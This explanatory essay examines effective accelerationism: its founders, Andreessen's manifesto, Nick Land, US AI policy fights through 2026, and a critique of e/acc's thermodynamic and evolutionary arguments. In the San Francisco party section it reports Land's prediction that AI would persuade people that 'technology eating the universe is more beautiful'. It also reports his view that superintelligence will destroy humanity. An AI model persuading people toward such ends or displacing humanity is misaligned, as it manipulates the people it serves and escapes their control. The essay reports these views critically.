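In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. Forbes supported the identification with a voice comparison by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver, and said that naming him was in the public interest. Verdon, whose account had about 67,000 followers, told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian". He has since spoken under his own name. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the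 investor Joe Lonsdale says Verdon started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements". Officials had also noticed the movement by December 2023, when Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned a defence conference that breaking things was too dangerous an approach to AI.

### The Notes as a chain of claims

On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the fullest early statement of effective accelerationism. They describe it as a set of quickly assembled points, and it moves from physics to politics in about two pages. Its main claims follow in order, in plainer words.

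1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to arrange itself so that it captures more of this energy and disperses it. Verdon and bayeslord take this idea, dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter gets better at it.
2. Living things are especially good at it. An organism that copies itself leaves more consumers of energy behind, so evolution is a special case of the first claim.
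3. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, because an intelligent creature can spot a useful pattern within its own lifetime. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
4. Groups of agents, such as firms and states, form larger wholes, or "meta-organisms". Civilisation is a still larger whole made up of these.
5. Under capitalism, meta-organisms compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence.
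6. Such a system adapts faster when its members differ more. Verdon and bayeslord base this on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the rate at which a population's average fitness changes to the variance in fitness within it.
7. Central control reduces this variety, because officials simplify society in order to manage it. It also fails in its own terms. Officials never have enough information about so complex a system, and corruption or error at the top affects everything below.
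8. People should therefore let the system adapt by itself, and should help it towards its limit, the technocapital singularity. In doing so they follow the "will of the universe".

The fourth and fifth claims extend the argument from organisms to companies. Only the eighth is a recommendation, and it is derived from a description of what the universe favours. A reader could also accept the case against central control without any thermodynamics. That case resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's older argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. But a reader who accepted it on those grounds alone would have no particular reason to want a singularity.

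Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and expects that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. He and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They also tell readers not to worry about highly intelligent machines without consciousness, arguing that conscious machines would outcompete them.

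A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but the physics is new. Land's loop between commerce and industry begins around 1500, whereas Verdon and bayeslord trace theirs back to the origin of life and so present the growth of markets as the latest stage of a much older process.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. According to Wikipedia, it has 5,200 words in fifteen parts, with titles such as "The Techno-Capital Machine", "Becoming Technological Supermen" and "The Enemy". Most of it is short declarations that begin with "We believe".

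Its economics is familiar free-market doctrine. Andreessen argues that people do things for each other out of love, for money or under force. Since love does not work between millions of strangers, he says, an economy must run on money or force, and money is better. He thinks markets lift people out of poverty, while central planners have no need to care about the individual. He also argues that markets sustain growth by rewarding inventors, whose inventions make goods cheaper. People then want new things, which gives the next inventors work. He calls the combination of markets and technology the techno-capital machine, and credits the phrase to Land. He expects that, with cheap energy and AI, it will produce an abundance that could support 50 billion people.

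Andreessen insists in the manifesto that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists many such ideas, including sustainability, social responsibility, "tech ethics", "trust and safety", the precautionary principle and existential risk, meaning the danger that something destroys humanity. He also attacks monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the officials who supervise them. Fortune (2023) found it funny that he condemns experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" and who play God with other people's lives, since many people would describe Silicon Valley that way. Andreessen also claims that slowing AI causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

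Andreessen clearly sympathized with e/acc, though he did not write the manifesto as an official e/acc document. His closing list of 56 "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Land. He also says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". This definition conflicts with Land's account, in which nobody propels the process.

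### Three versions of one idea

| | What drives the process | What becomes of humans | What one should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | A loop between commerce and technology with no purpose beyond its own growth | They are its temporary host, and machines replace them | Very little, since it is too late to decide anything |
| Verdon | A tendency of matter to capture energy, which markets and AI continue | They may live on, but intelligence moves into other materials | Build AI, and keep markets varied and free of central control |
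| Andreessen | Free markets and human ambition | They become richer, more numerous and more capable | Invest, invent and resist regulation |

Andreessen adopts Land's idea that capitalism and technology form a self-reinforcing process, but he claims that the process serves people, whereas Land thought it was indifferent to them. Andreessen does not explain why it would serve them. His best argument is that it has done so up to now, since people in market economies live longer and own more than their ancestors did. Land could accept those facts and still say the benefit is temporary.

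Verdon shares Andreessen's cheerfulness and wants people to build companies, but like Land, he does not require the beneficiaries of the process to be human.

They also differ about whether it makes sense to advise people on what to do. Land wrote in 2017 that society was losing its capacity to make decisions, and that "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." A movement with newsletters, investors and lobbyists must believe the opposite, because nobody would need to pay for a campaign to protect acceleration if nothing could stop it. Verdon can reply that people can change the speed of acceleration but not its direction. This is probably the most coherent position open to e/acc.

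### Land comes to San Francisco

In early 2026 Land made his first public appearance in the United States in ten years. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a party of about a hundred people at a San Francisco mansion, hosted by David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. Land had been flown in by Richard Craib, the founder of Numerai, a hedge fund whose trades are made by AI. Craib told the magazine that Land was especially taken with the fund's chief data officer, who was working hard to replace himself with AI. Land had imagined something very close to this in "Teleoplexy", where finance automates itself.

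Land shared the stage with Curtis Yarvin, the other main theorist of neoreaction, whom he had never met. According to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, Land said he would still love to see the world break up into a patchwork of very small states, but thought nobody expected it in the short term. Yarvin talked at length, and the audience grew bored.

Afterwards, people talked around a fire pit, where many of the young people said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone asked what the point of politics was if humanity was doomed, and someone else asked about the point of having children. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct the machines towards human ends. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

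Andreessen has called Land his favourite philosopher, and a podcast from his firm, a16z, has discussed him. So Land has readers among people with money and technical power. But the New Yorker's reporter noticed no particular right-wing sympathies in the questions at the fire pit, and found the AI workers strikingly unsure about the world they were building. Although they admired Land, neither account of the party offers evidence that they build anything differently because of him.

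### The quarrel with effective altruism

Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers humanity faces. They reason that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Because humanity could not try again if such a machine killed everyone, they think even a small chance of this justifies developing AI slowly.

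Supporters of e/acc mostly consider the chance negligible. They also think the proposed remedy is more dangerous than the problem it is meant to solve, since it would put the most powerful technology in history under the control of a few governments and laboratories. They would prefer many AI systems competing in an open market and keeping each other in check. They believe people discover what is dangerous by building things and seeing what goes wrong.

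Much of this disagreement depends on whether humanity would survive its mistakes. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, which was possible because no crash threatened humanity as a whole. Learning by doing may work just as well for AI if small failures come before large ones, but it cannot work if humanity does not survive the first serious failure. We cannot determine which of these situations we are in from a general preference for boldness or caution.

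The founders of e/acc do not oppose all safety work. In 2023, Bayeslord complained about people who claimed they did, and he called "reliability engineering" valuable. He added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". He objected to basing policy on fear and to the people who would gain power from it.

The two movements also disagree about money. Mother Jones quotes Jezos's view that giving to charity is a waste because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He advised people to invest in start-ups instead. Andreessen holds that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". An effective altruist would compare the good done by a particular investment with the good done by spending the same sum on, say, malaria nets, which neither man does in these remarks.

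The quarrel reached newspaper readers in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors who voted against him had ties to effective altruism. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, to the delight of e/acc's supporters. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White dismissed both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. This may explain why both movements appeal to rich people in technology, but it doesn't settle which side is right about the risk. Accelerationists and AI safety advocates later spent more than a hundred million dollars backing opposite sides in elections, which suggests that they take the disagreement seriously.

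Land is an awkward ally for effective accelerationists. He expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, as the most pessimistic safety researchers do, but he does not want to prevent it.

### California's SB 1047

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The first big fight over AI legislation took place in California.

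In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering new AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

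Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, and e/acc's supporters celebrated the veto. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed the bill, as had the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Li feared the bill would harm university researchers and developers who share their models openly. One can hold either view without wanting a technocapital singularity, so the veto is weak evidence of e/acc's strength. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

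### Washington and the states

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. His AI adviser was the investor David Sacks. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with Sriram Krishnan, who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz. Journalists in Washington began to use "accelerationist" for anyone who wanted rapid deployment of AI and light regulation. Sacks fits this description, but he bases his case on American competition with other countries rather than on thermodynamics.

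State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. In *Failing the Future*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht calls this kind of proposal "empty" preemption, because it would have overridden the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones.

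After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The privacy group EPIC responded that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

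The pressure had mixed results in the states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, and considered the bill unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with almost 70 per cent of the vote. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law with a milder version in May, before any court had ruled.

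Leicht considers the contest a draw, with no moratorium and no substantive regulation. He thinks this is a poor result for people whose allies controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### The "decel" complaint

Supporters of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. In 2026 the Trump administration itself began to hold back AI models, which gave some e/acc supporters who had helped to elect Trump reason to wonder whether he was a decel.

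The White House first intervened over Mythos, an Anthropic model with capabilities that matter to national security. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no fixed threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration on AI, called the result an informal and highly improvised licensing system. In May there was talk of a formal order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that wealthy technologists persuaded Trump to drop it, although much of his movement favoured regulation.

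Their success was brief. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models after a White House directive, and that the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had left his post by then, objected publicly. He recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by supporting innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

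Trump also issued an executive order on advanced AI that year. It applies only to cyber capabilities, but Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* calls it a watershed and counts Sacks among the losers. Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed the risks of AI, was now urging Congress to deal with "catastrophic risk".

The 404 Media headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* sums up the complaint, which is about half right. The administration did delay particular models, which e/acc's supporters would have called tyranny if Biden had done it, but it kept fighting general rules. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of state laws like Colorado's.

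The accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI fits neither label well. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). Safety advocates had wanted auditors for years. But the accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court can enforce it. It therefore creates none of the central control that Verdon and bayeslord object to.

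### Money and the midterm elections

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour a single national framework for AI and raised $125 million in its first few months. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists Lonsdale among the donors.

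AI safety advocates had their own network, Public First. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, one of its committees raised 80 million dollars, half of it from Anthropic. In a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and Public First spent 15 million for him. He lost in June.

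The general election on 3 November went differently. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals, with two races still undecided.

| | Spent | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

On these numbers, Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because it backed many people in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House with help from Public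 First. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, although Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had also given 116 million dollars of their own money over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Two-thirds of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The columnist Ezra Klein had warned in October 2023 that "reactionary futurism" would slow things down, because its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. The election is consistent with his warning but doesn't confirm it, since voters also objected to data centres in their neighbourhoods and a series of AI-enabled hacks, and probably few had read an accelerationist manifesto.

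### One rulebook or fifty

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override state AI rules. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this one of a run of setbacks for the industry.

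The head of CCIA, Matt Schruers, debated federal preemption with Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three agreed that AI needs more oversight. Schruers wanted a single set of rules for all fifty states, and said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". This is an ordinary business complaint about the cost of complying with different laws. A firm with this complaint could accept quite strict regulation if the rules were the same in every state. Even Leading the Future had begun to endorse regulation by then.

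Someone who accepts all the claims in the *Notes* could not be content with that. Verdon and bayeslord object to central control as such, and they want many small jurisdictions with different rules to compete for members and capital. Here they are closer to Fiefia, who defended the states as "laboratories of democracy", than to the trade group. They could answer that the states are not really separate experiments. A company usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for the whole country.

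Andreessen is harder to classify because he believes in the philosophy and his firm has also invested in dozens of AI companies that would gain from lighter rules. Verdon, too, runs a company that sells to the AI industry. These financial interests do not show that either man is insincere, but they make it impossible to tell from the lobbying alone how much the philosophy motivates it.

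## Progress as a law of nature

Effective accelerationists claim that physics supports their view. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* builds its argument on the idea that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures and disperses more energy. The argument works only if physics does favour such matter and evolution turns that tendency into ever greater intelligence. Both steps start from real science, but Verdon and bayeslord conclude much more from it than most of the scientists did.

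### Entropy, free energy and driven systems

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same to us. Ten coins can show ten heads in only one way, but they can show five heads and five tails in 252 ways. Physicists define entropy as the logarithm of this number, so in the simplest units the first state has an entropy of 0 and the second 5.5. Anyone who shakes ten heads will almost certainly get a more mixed result, because there are more ways to be mixed. The same reasoning applied to atoms leads to the second law of thermodynamics, that the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls.

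Free energy is energy that can still do work. A bathtub of water at room temperature contains far more energy than a phone battery, but it can't charge a phone because the water and the room are in balance. When the phone runs, the battery's free energy turns into heat that spreads through the room and entropy rises, a process physicists call dissipation.

Living things are highly ordered, but they do not break the second law. They take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own. They are driven systems, meaning that an outside source keeps supplying them with free energy. Another example is a shallow pan of oil over a flame. If the flame is strong enough, the oil organises itself into a regular pattern of rolling cells that carry heat upwards. The chemist Ilya Prigogine won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for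 his work on such structures. The Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Fuel Cuts, Part 2* presents Jeremy England, the physicist cited in the *Notes*, as his successor.

### The Crooks theorem

In 1999 Gavin Crooks published *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, which made the second law more precise. His theorem compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

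*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = e^*s*

Here *s* is the entropy produced on the way. If *s* is 0, the process is as likely to run backwards as forwards. If *s* is 1, the forward direction is 2.7 times as likely, and if *s* is 10, about 22,000 times as likely. Processes involving single molecules often produce so little entropy that researchers can watch them run in both directions. *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) recounts how experimenters have used this to calculate differences in free energy from repeated measurements of work. For larger objects, reversal is far less likely. The LessWrong forum post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics, gives the example of a billiard ball. A ball that rolls to a stop produces roughly 10²⁰ units of entropy, so nobody will ever see it regain its energy from the cloth.

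Verdon and bayeslord write that dissipative adaptation comes from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but no single theorem has that name. In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski found that the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states can be calculated from repeated measurements of the work done on a system, however violently the system is disturbed. *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) explains that this result follows from Crooks's by averaging, so naming the two men together makes sense. Two Soviet physicists, Bochkov and Kuzovlev, had done related work earlier, which *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) describes as largely unnoticed. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result that relates a system's fluctuations at equilibrium to its response to small disturbances. Unlike Jarzynski's relation, which is exact, it holds only approximately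 and only near equilibrium, and living things are not near equilibrium.

These theorems don't support the conclusion, which is a bigger problem than the muddled name. Crooks's theorem compares the probability of a process with that of its own reversal, not with that of a different process. For example, a library fire produces so much entropy that the ashes will never turn back into books, but this doesn't mean that libraries are likely to burn.

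### England's inequality

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, asked how much entropy something must produce when it copies itself. His argument takes four steps.

1. Begin with one replicator and the ingredients for another, and end with two replicators.
2. Let *g* be the rate at which a replicator makes copies and *d* the rate at which a new copy falls back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Over a short time, copying is then *g*/*d* times likelier than its reversal.
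3. Crooks's theorem links this ratio to the entropy produced. Copying can follow countless microscopic routes that produce different amounts, so for the average the equation becomes an inequality.
4. The average entropy production *s* is therefore at least the logarithm of the ratio: *s* ≥ ln(*g*/*d*).

England worked through an example in the preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012). Chemists had made an RNA molecule that doubled its numbers in an hour, while RNA has a half-life of about four years. Four years is about 35,000 hours, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. Each copy must therefore produce at least 10.5 units of entropy, which England converts to about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10, so the molecule works fairly close to the limit. DNA lasts for about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories,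 so the same reaction would not release enough energy for a DNA molecule to copy itself as quickly.

To calculate the minimum entropy the gut bacterium *E. coli* must produce when it divides, England needed the probability that a new cell would turn back into food. In its place, he used the probability that all the bonds holding the cell's proteins together would break spontaneously within one generation, which can be as short as 20 minutes. He estimated this at e to the power of minus 67 billion, which makes the minimum about 67 billion units of entropy per division. He estimated that the cell actually produces about 330 billion units, or five times the minimum.

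Artemy Kolchinsky thinks these comparisons do not work. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky 2024) points out that if a replicator can break down directly into its ingredients, the ingredients can also form a replicator without a parent, because every microscopic process can run in reverse. He shows that if copying and this kind of breakdown both happened at fixed rates per replicator, replicators would have to form without parents at least as fast as with them. Parents would then make no difference, so they would not be replicators.

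Real replicators usually decay into waste, as when water breaks RNA apart, rather than by reversing the reaction that built them. England used the rate of such decay in place of the rate of true reversal, which he assumed was slower still. Kolchinsky replies that the two rates have no fixed relation. When enough of the right by-product is present, RNA has been observed to break down by true reversal at a rate of a minute per unit of the chain, compared with England's four years for decay in water. The assumption is probably safe for bacteria, but the inequality is then very weak. Real *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and with that figure the formula requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. This is about 50 billion times less than a division actually produces, and less than the breakdown of a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, produces.

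The general relation behind England's inequality is better supported. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived it from different assumptions in *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), and Kolchinsky accepts it too. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports a milder objection, that England's "generalized second law" is unnecessary because physicists could already track the entropy flowing in and out of an open system.

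Even if England's inequality were correct in every detail, it would not support e/acc, because it only sets a minimum on the entropy a replicator must produce. Suppose two replicators both have a *g*/*d* of 1,000, so that each must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy per copy. One produces 7 units and the other 700. Both satisfy the inequality, so we cannot use it to predict which will spread. If they live on the same limited food, the one that produces less entropy may well outcompete the other, because it can make more copies from the same amount of food. The DNA example also counts against the *Notes*. DNA cannot copy itself as fast as RNA because it would have to dissipate more to do so.

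### Dissipative adaptation

England's later hypothesis is more useful to Verdon and bayeslord because it does compare different futures. With Nikolay Perunov and Robert Marsland, in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he considered a driven system that starts in one state and might end up in either of two others, B or C. Somewhat simplified, their result is:

*P*(B) / *P*(C) = e^(energy + reversal + dissipation)

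Each term in the exponent is a difference between B and C. The first term favours the state with less internal energy, as in ordinary thermodynamics. The second favours the state from which the system could more easily return to its starting state, which in practice depends on the barriers along the way. The third favours the state that the system reached by absorbing and dissipating more work. A further correction accounts for rare routes that dissipate very little.

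The word "exponentially" therefore has a real basis. With everything else equal, a system that dissipates 5 more units on the way to B than on the way to C is e⁵, or about 148, times likelier to end up in B. But everything else is rarely equal. If the reversal term favours C by 8 units, the total is −3, and C is about 20 times likelier despite B's advantage. Nobody can calculate the reversal term for anything as complicated as a cell. The critic on LessWrong found no mistake in the derivation but complained that in practice it amounts to saying that life happens unless it doesn't.

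*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* also gives "well-adapted" an unusual meaning. A structure is well adapted if it has a history of being closely matched to the outside source that drives it, and so of absorbing a lot of work from it. England and his colleagues mention sand dunes and hurricanes among the structures found in the non-equilibrium world, and hurricanes use an enormous amount of energy without becoming intelligent.

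England was fairly cautious about this idea. In his 2015 article *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, he calls it a "hypothesized mechanism". A commenter on the LessWrong critique quotes a passage from the article in which England warns that a system that has absorbed energy in the past will not necessarily be able to keep absorbing it. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's voice, for example, absorbs a great deal of energy and may shatter. He adds that one cannot assume that dissipation always increases over time. Close to equilibrium, as Prigogine had found, a system settles into the state that produces the least entropy.

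England and colleagues published the first tests, two computer simulations, in 2017. In one, particles formed and broke bonds while a periodic force shook them, and they tended to settle into structures that resonated with the force. In the other, a randomly wired network of chemical reactions reached rare states, in which outside forces drove it very hard, unusually often. These results support the idea that dissipative adaptation can happen, at least in systems that its supporters designed. In 2021 England and others reported on small robots that flapped their arms inside a ring and fell into coordinated dances. They predicted the dances using a quantity they called "rattling", which measures how randomly the driving force jostles a system. The robots spent most of their time in arrangements with little rattling. Rattling may be a better guide to self-organisation than dissipation is, and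 it gives no reason to expect systems to use more and more energy.

England has made no well-known statement about e/acc, but he has objected to an ambitious reading of his work before. After Dan Brown put him in a novel, England wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Brown had misunderstood what the research implied for religion, according to the Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*. Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016) reports that he avoids words like "consciousness" because he finds them too loaded. Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, call consciousness a "simple phase transition".

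### Trees, planets and black holes

*the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* tests the idea on larger and larger systems. A tree turns sunlight into sugar, burns the sugar and gives off heat. If someone cuts the tree down, the sunlight warms the bare soil instead. Almost the same amount of energy becomes heat in both cases, so dissipation gives little reason to expect a tree. A commenter replied that a tree probably dissipates more than bare ground, and the author answered that it depends on the colour of the soil.

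The whole Earth is similar, in that sunlight arrives and heat leaves for space whether or not anything lives here. Mercury is smaller but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it is lifeless. It lacks the Earth's suitable chemistry, which the dissipation term leaves out.

England's result does not apply to the universe as a whole, because it requires an outside source of work and, as far as anyone knows, the universe has none. Even if maximizing total entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to achieve it, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than stars, planets and living things together. Throwing a large amount of food into a black hole would produce far more entropy than letting bacteria eat it.

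In a reply to a comment, the author imagines a civilisation that uses all the starlight in the Milky Way. To protect an inhabited system, it stops two black holes, each with three times the mass of the Sun, from merging. The author calculates that this one act prevents more entropy than the civilisation produces in over 3 trillion years. If the galaxy's starlight is taken as about 10³⁷ watts, the figure is closer to 200 billion years, which is still more than ten times the age of the universe.

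Verdon and bayeslord could limit their claim to Earth rather than the whole universe. Another commenter suggested this, arguing that the sensible question is whether dissipation favours complex structure in some systems. It probably does. But the "will of the universe" would then be only a local tendency that chemistry can override. It is a separate question whether even a universal tendency would give anyone a reason to act.

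### Whether evolution has a direction

One can use the history of life, without any thermodynamics, to test the claim that evolution leads to ever greater intelligence. The most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could have happened without any tendency towards complexity.

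Gould imagined a drunk man who leaves a bar and staggers along the pavement, with the bar's wall on one side and the gutter on the other. His steps are random, but he always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him from going far the other way. Life also began near a limit, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live by itself.

Suppose 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of 0, and each moves up or down by 1 at every step with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of moving down. After 100 steps, the average complexity is 7.5 and the most complex lineage has usually passed 30. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 79 and the most complex lineage is well over 300. Someone who looked only at the most complex lineages would see steady progress, even though nothing pushes the lineages upwards and 0 is still the most common level.

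The biologist Daniel McShea devised tests to distinguish this kind of spread from a drive towards complexity. If something drives lineages to become more complex, the simplest ones should disappear, and lineages that start well above the minimum possible complexity should gain complexity more often than they lose it. But bacteria are as abundant as ever, and when McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, he found no overall tendency towards greater complexity.

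Some evolutionary trends do look driven rather than random. In 2015 Noel Heim and colleagues reported that the average body volume of marine animals had risen about 150-fold in 540 million years, based on more than 17,000 genera. Random drift could not explain so large an increase, which came mainly from groups with large bodies producing more new genera. This is good evidence that evolution can have a direction. But larger animals, such as whale sharks, aren't necessarily more intelligent than smaller ones, such as octopuses.

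Another argument that evolution has a direction is convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes. Crows and apes, whose last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, separately evolved the ability to solve problems and use tools. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris concluded in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was more or less bound to appear. He may be right that some kind of cleverness was likely, but only one lineage has built a technological civilisation. We could not have found ourselves on a planet where none did, so our existence is weak evidence of how likely such a civilisation was.

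Chance has also mattered in experiments. Since 1988, Richard Lenski has followed twelve populations of *E. coli* descended from the same ancestor. After about 31,500 generations, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When his group restarted that population from frozen samples, only the later samples tended to evolve the ability again, apparently because it depended on earlier mutations with no obvious connection to citrate.

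Accelerationists could find better support in John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's work on evolution. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) describes a handful of changes in which things that used to reproduce separately began to reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, free-living bacteria became the mitochondria that supply complex cells with energy, and single cells became animals. Such steps are hard to undo, unlike those of Gould's drunk man, because the parts lose the ability to live alone. But this only prevents a return to the earlier state, and something else must cause further transitions. Many lineages evolved multicellular bodies independently, but complex cells seem to have arisen only once in some four billion years. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time.

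Many lineages have become simpler. Tapeworms have no gut because they live in other animals' intestines, surrounded by food. The barnacle *Sacculina* grows through the body of a crab as a mass of threads, and only its larva looks like a barnacle. *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal that lived on Majorca and Menorca without predators, evolved a brain about half the expected size. Brains use a lot of energy; a human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Natural selection may therefore favour a smaller brain when an animal can manage with one.

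The most awkward case for accelerationists is an experiment in which competition for faster growth removed almost everything a virus could do. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman put the virus's RNA into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new copies. He repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, leaving less and less time between transfers, so that only the fastest-copying RNA survived. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. It copied itself much faster than before but could no longer infect anything.

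### The Kardashev scale

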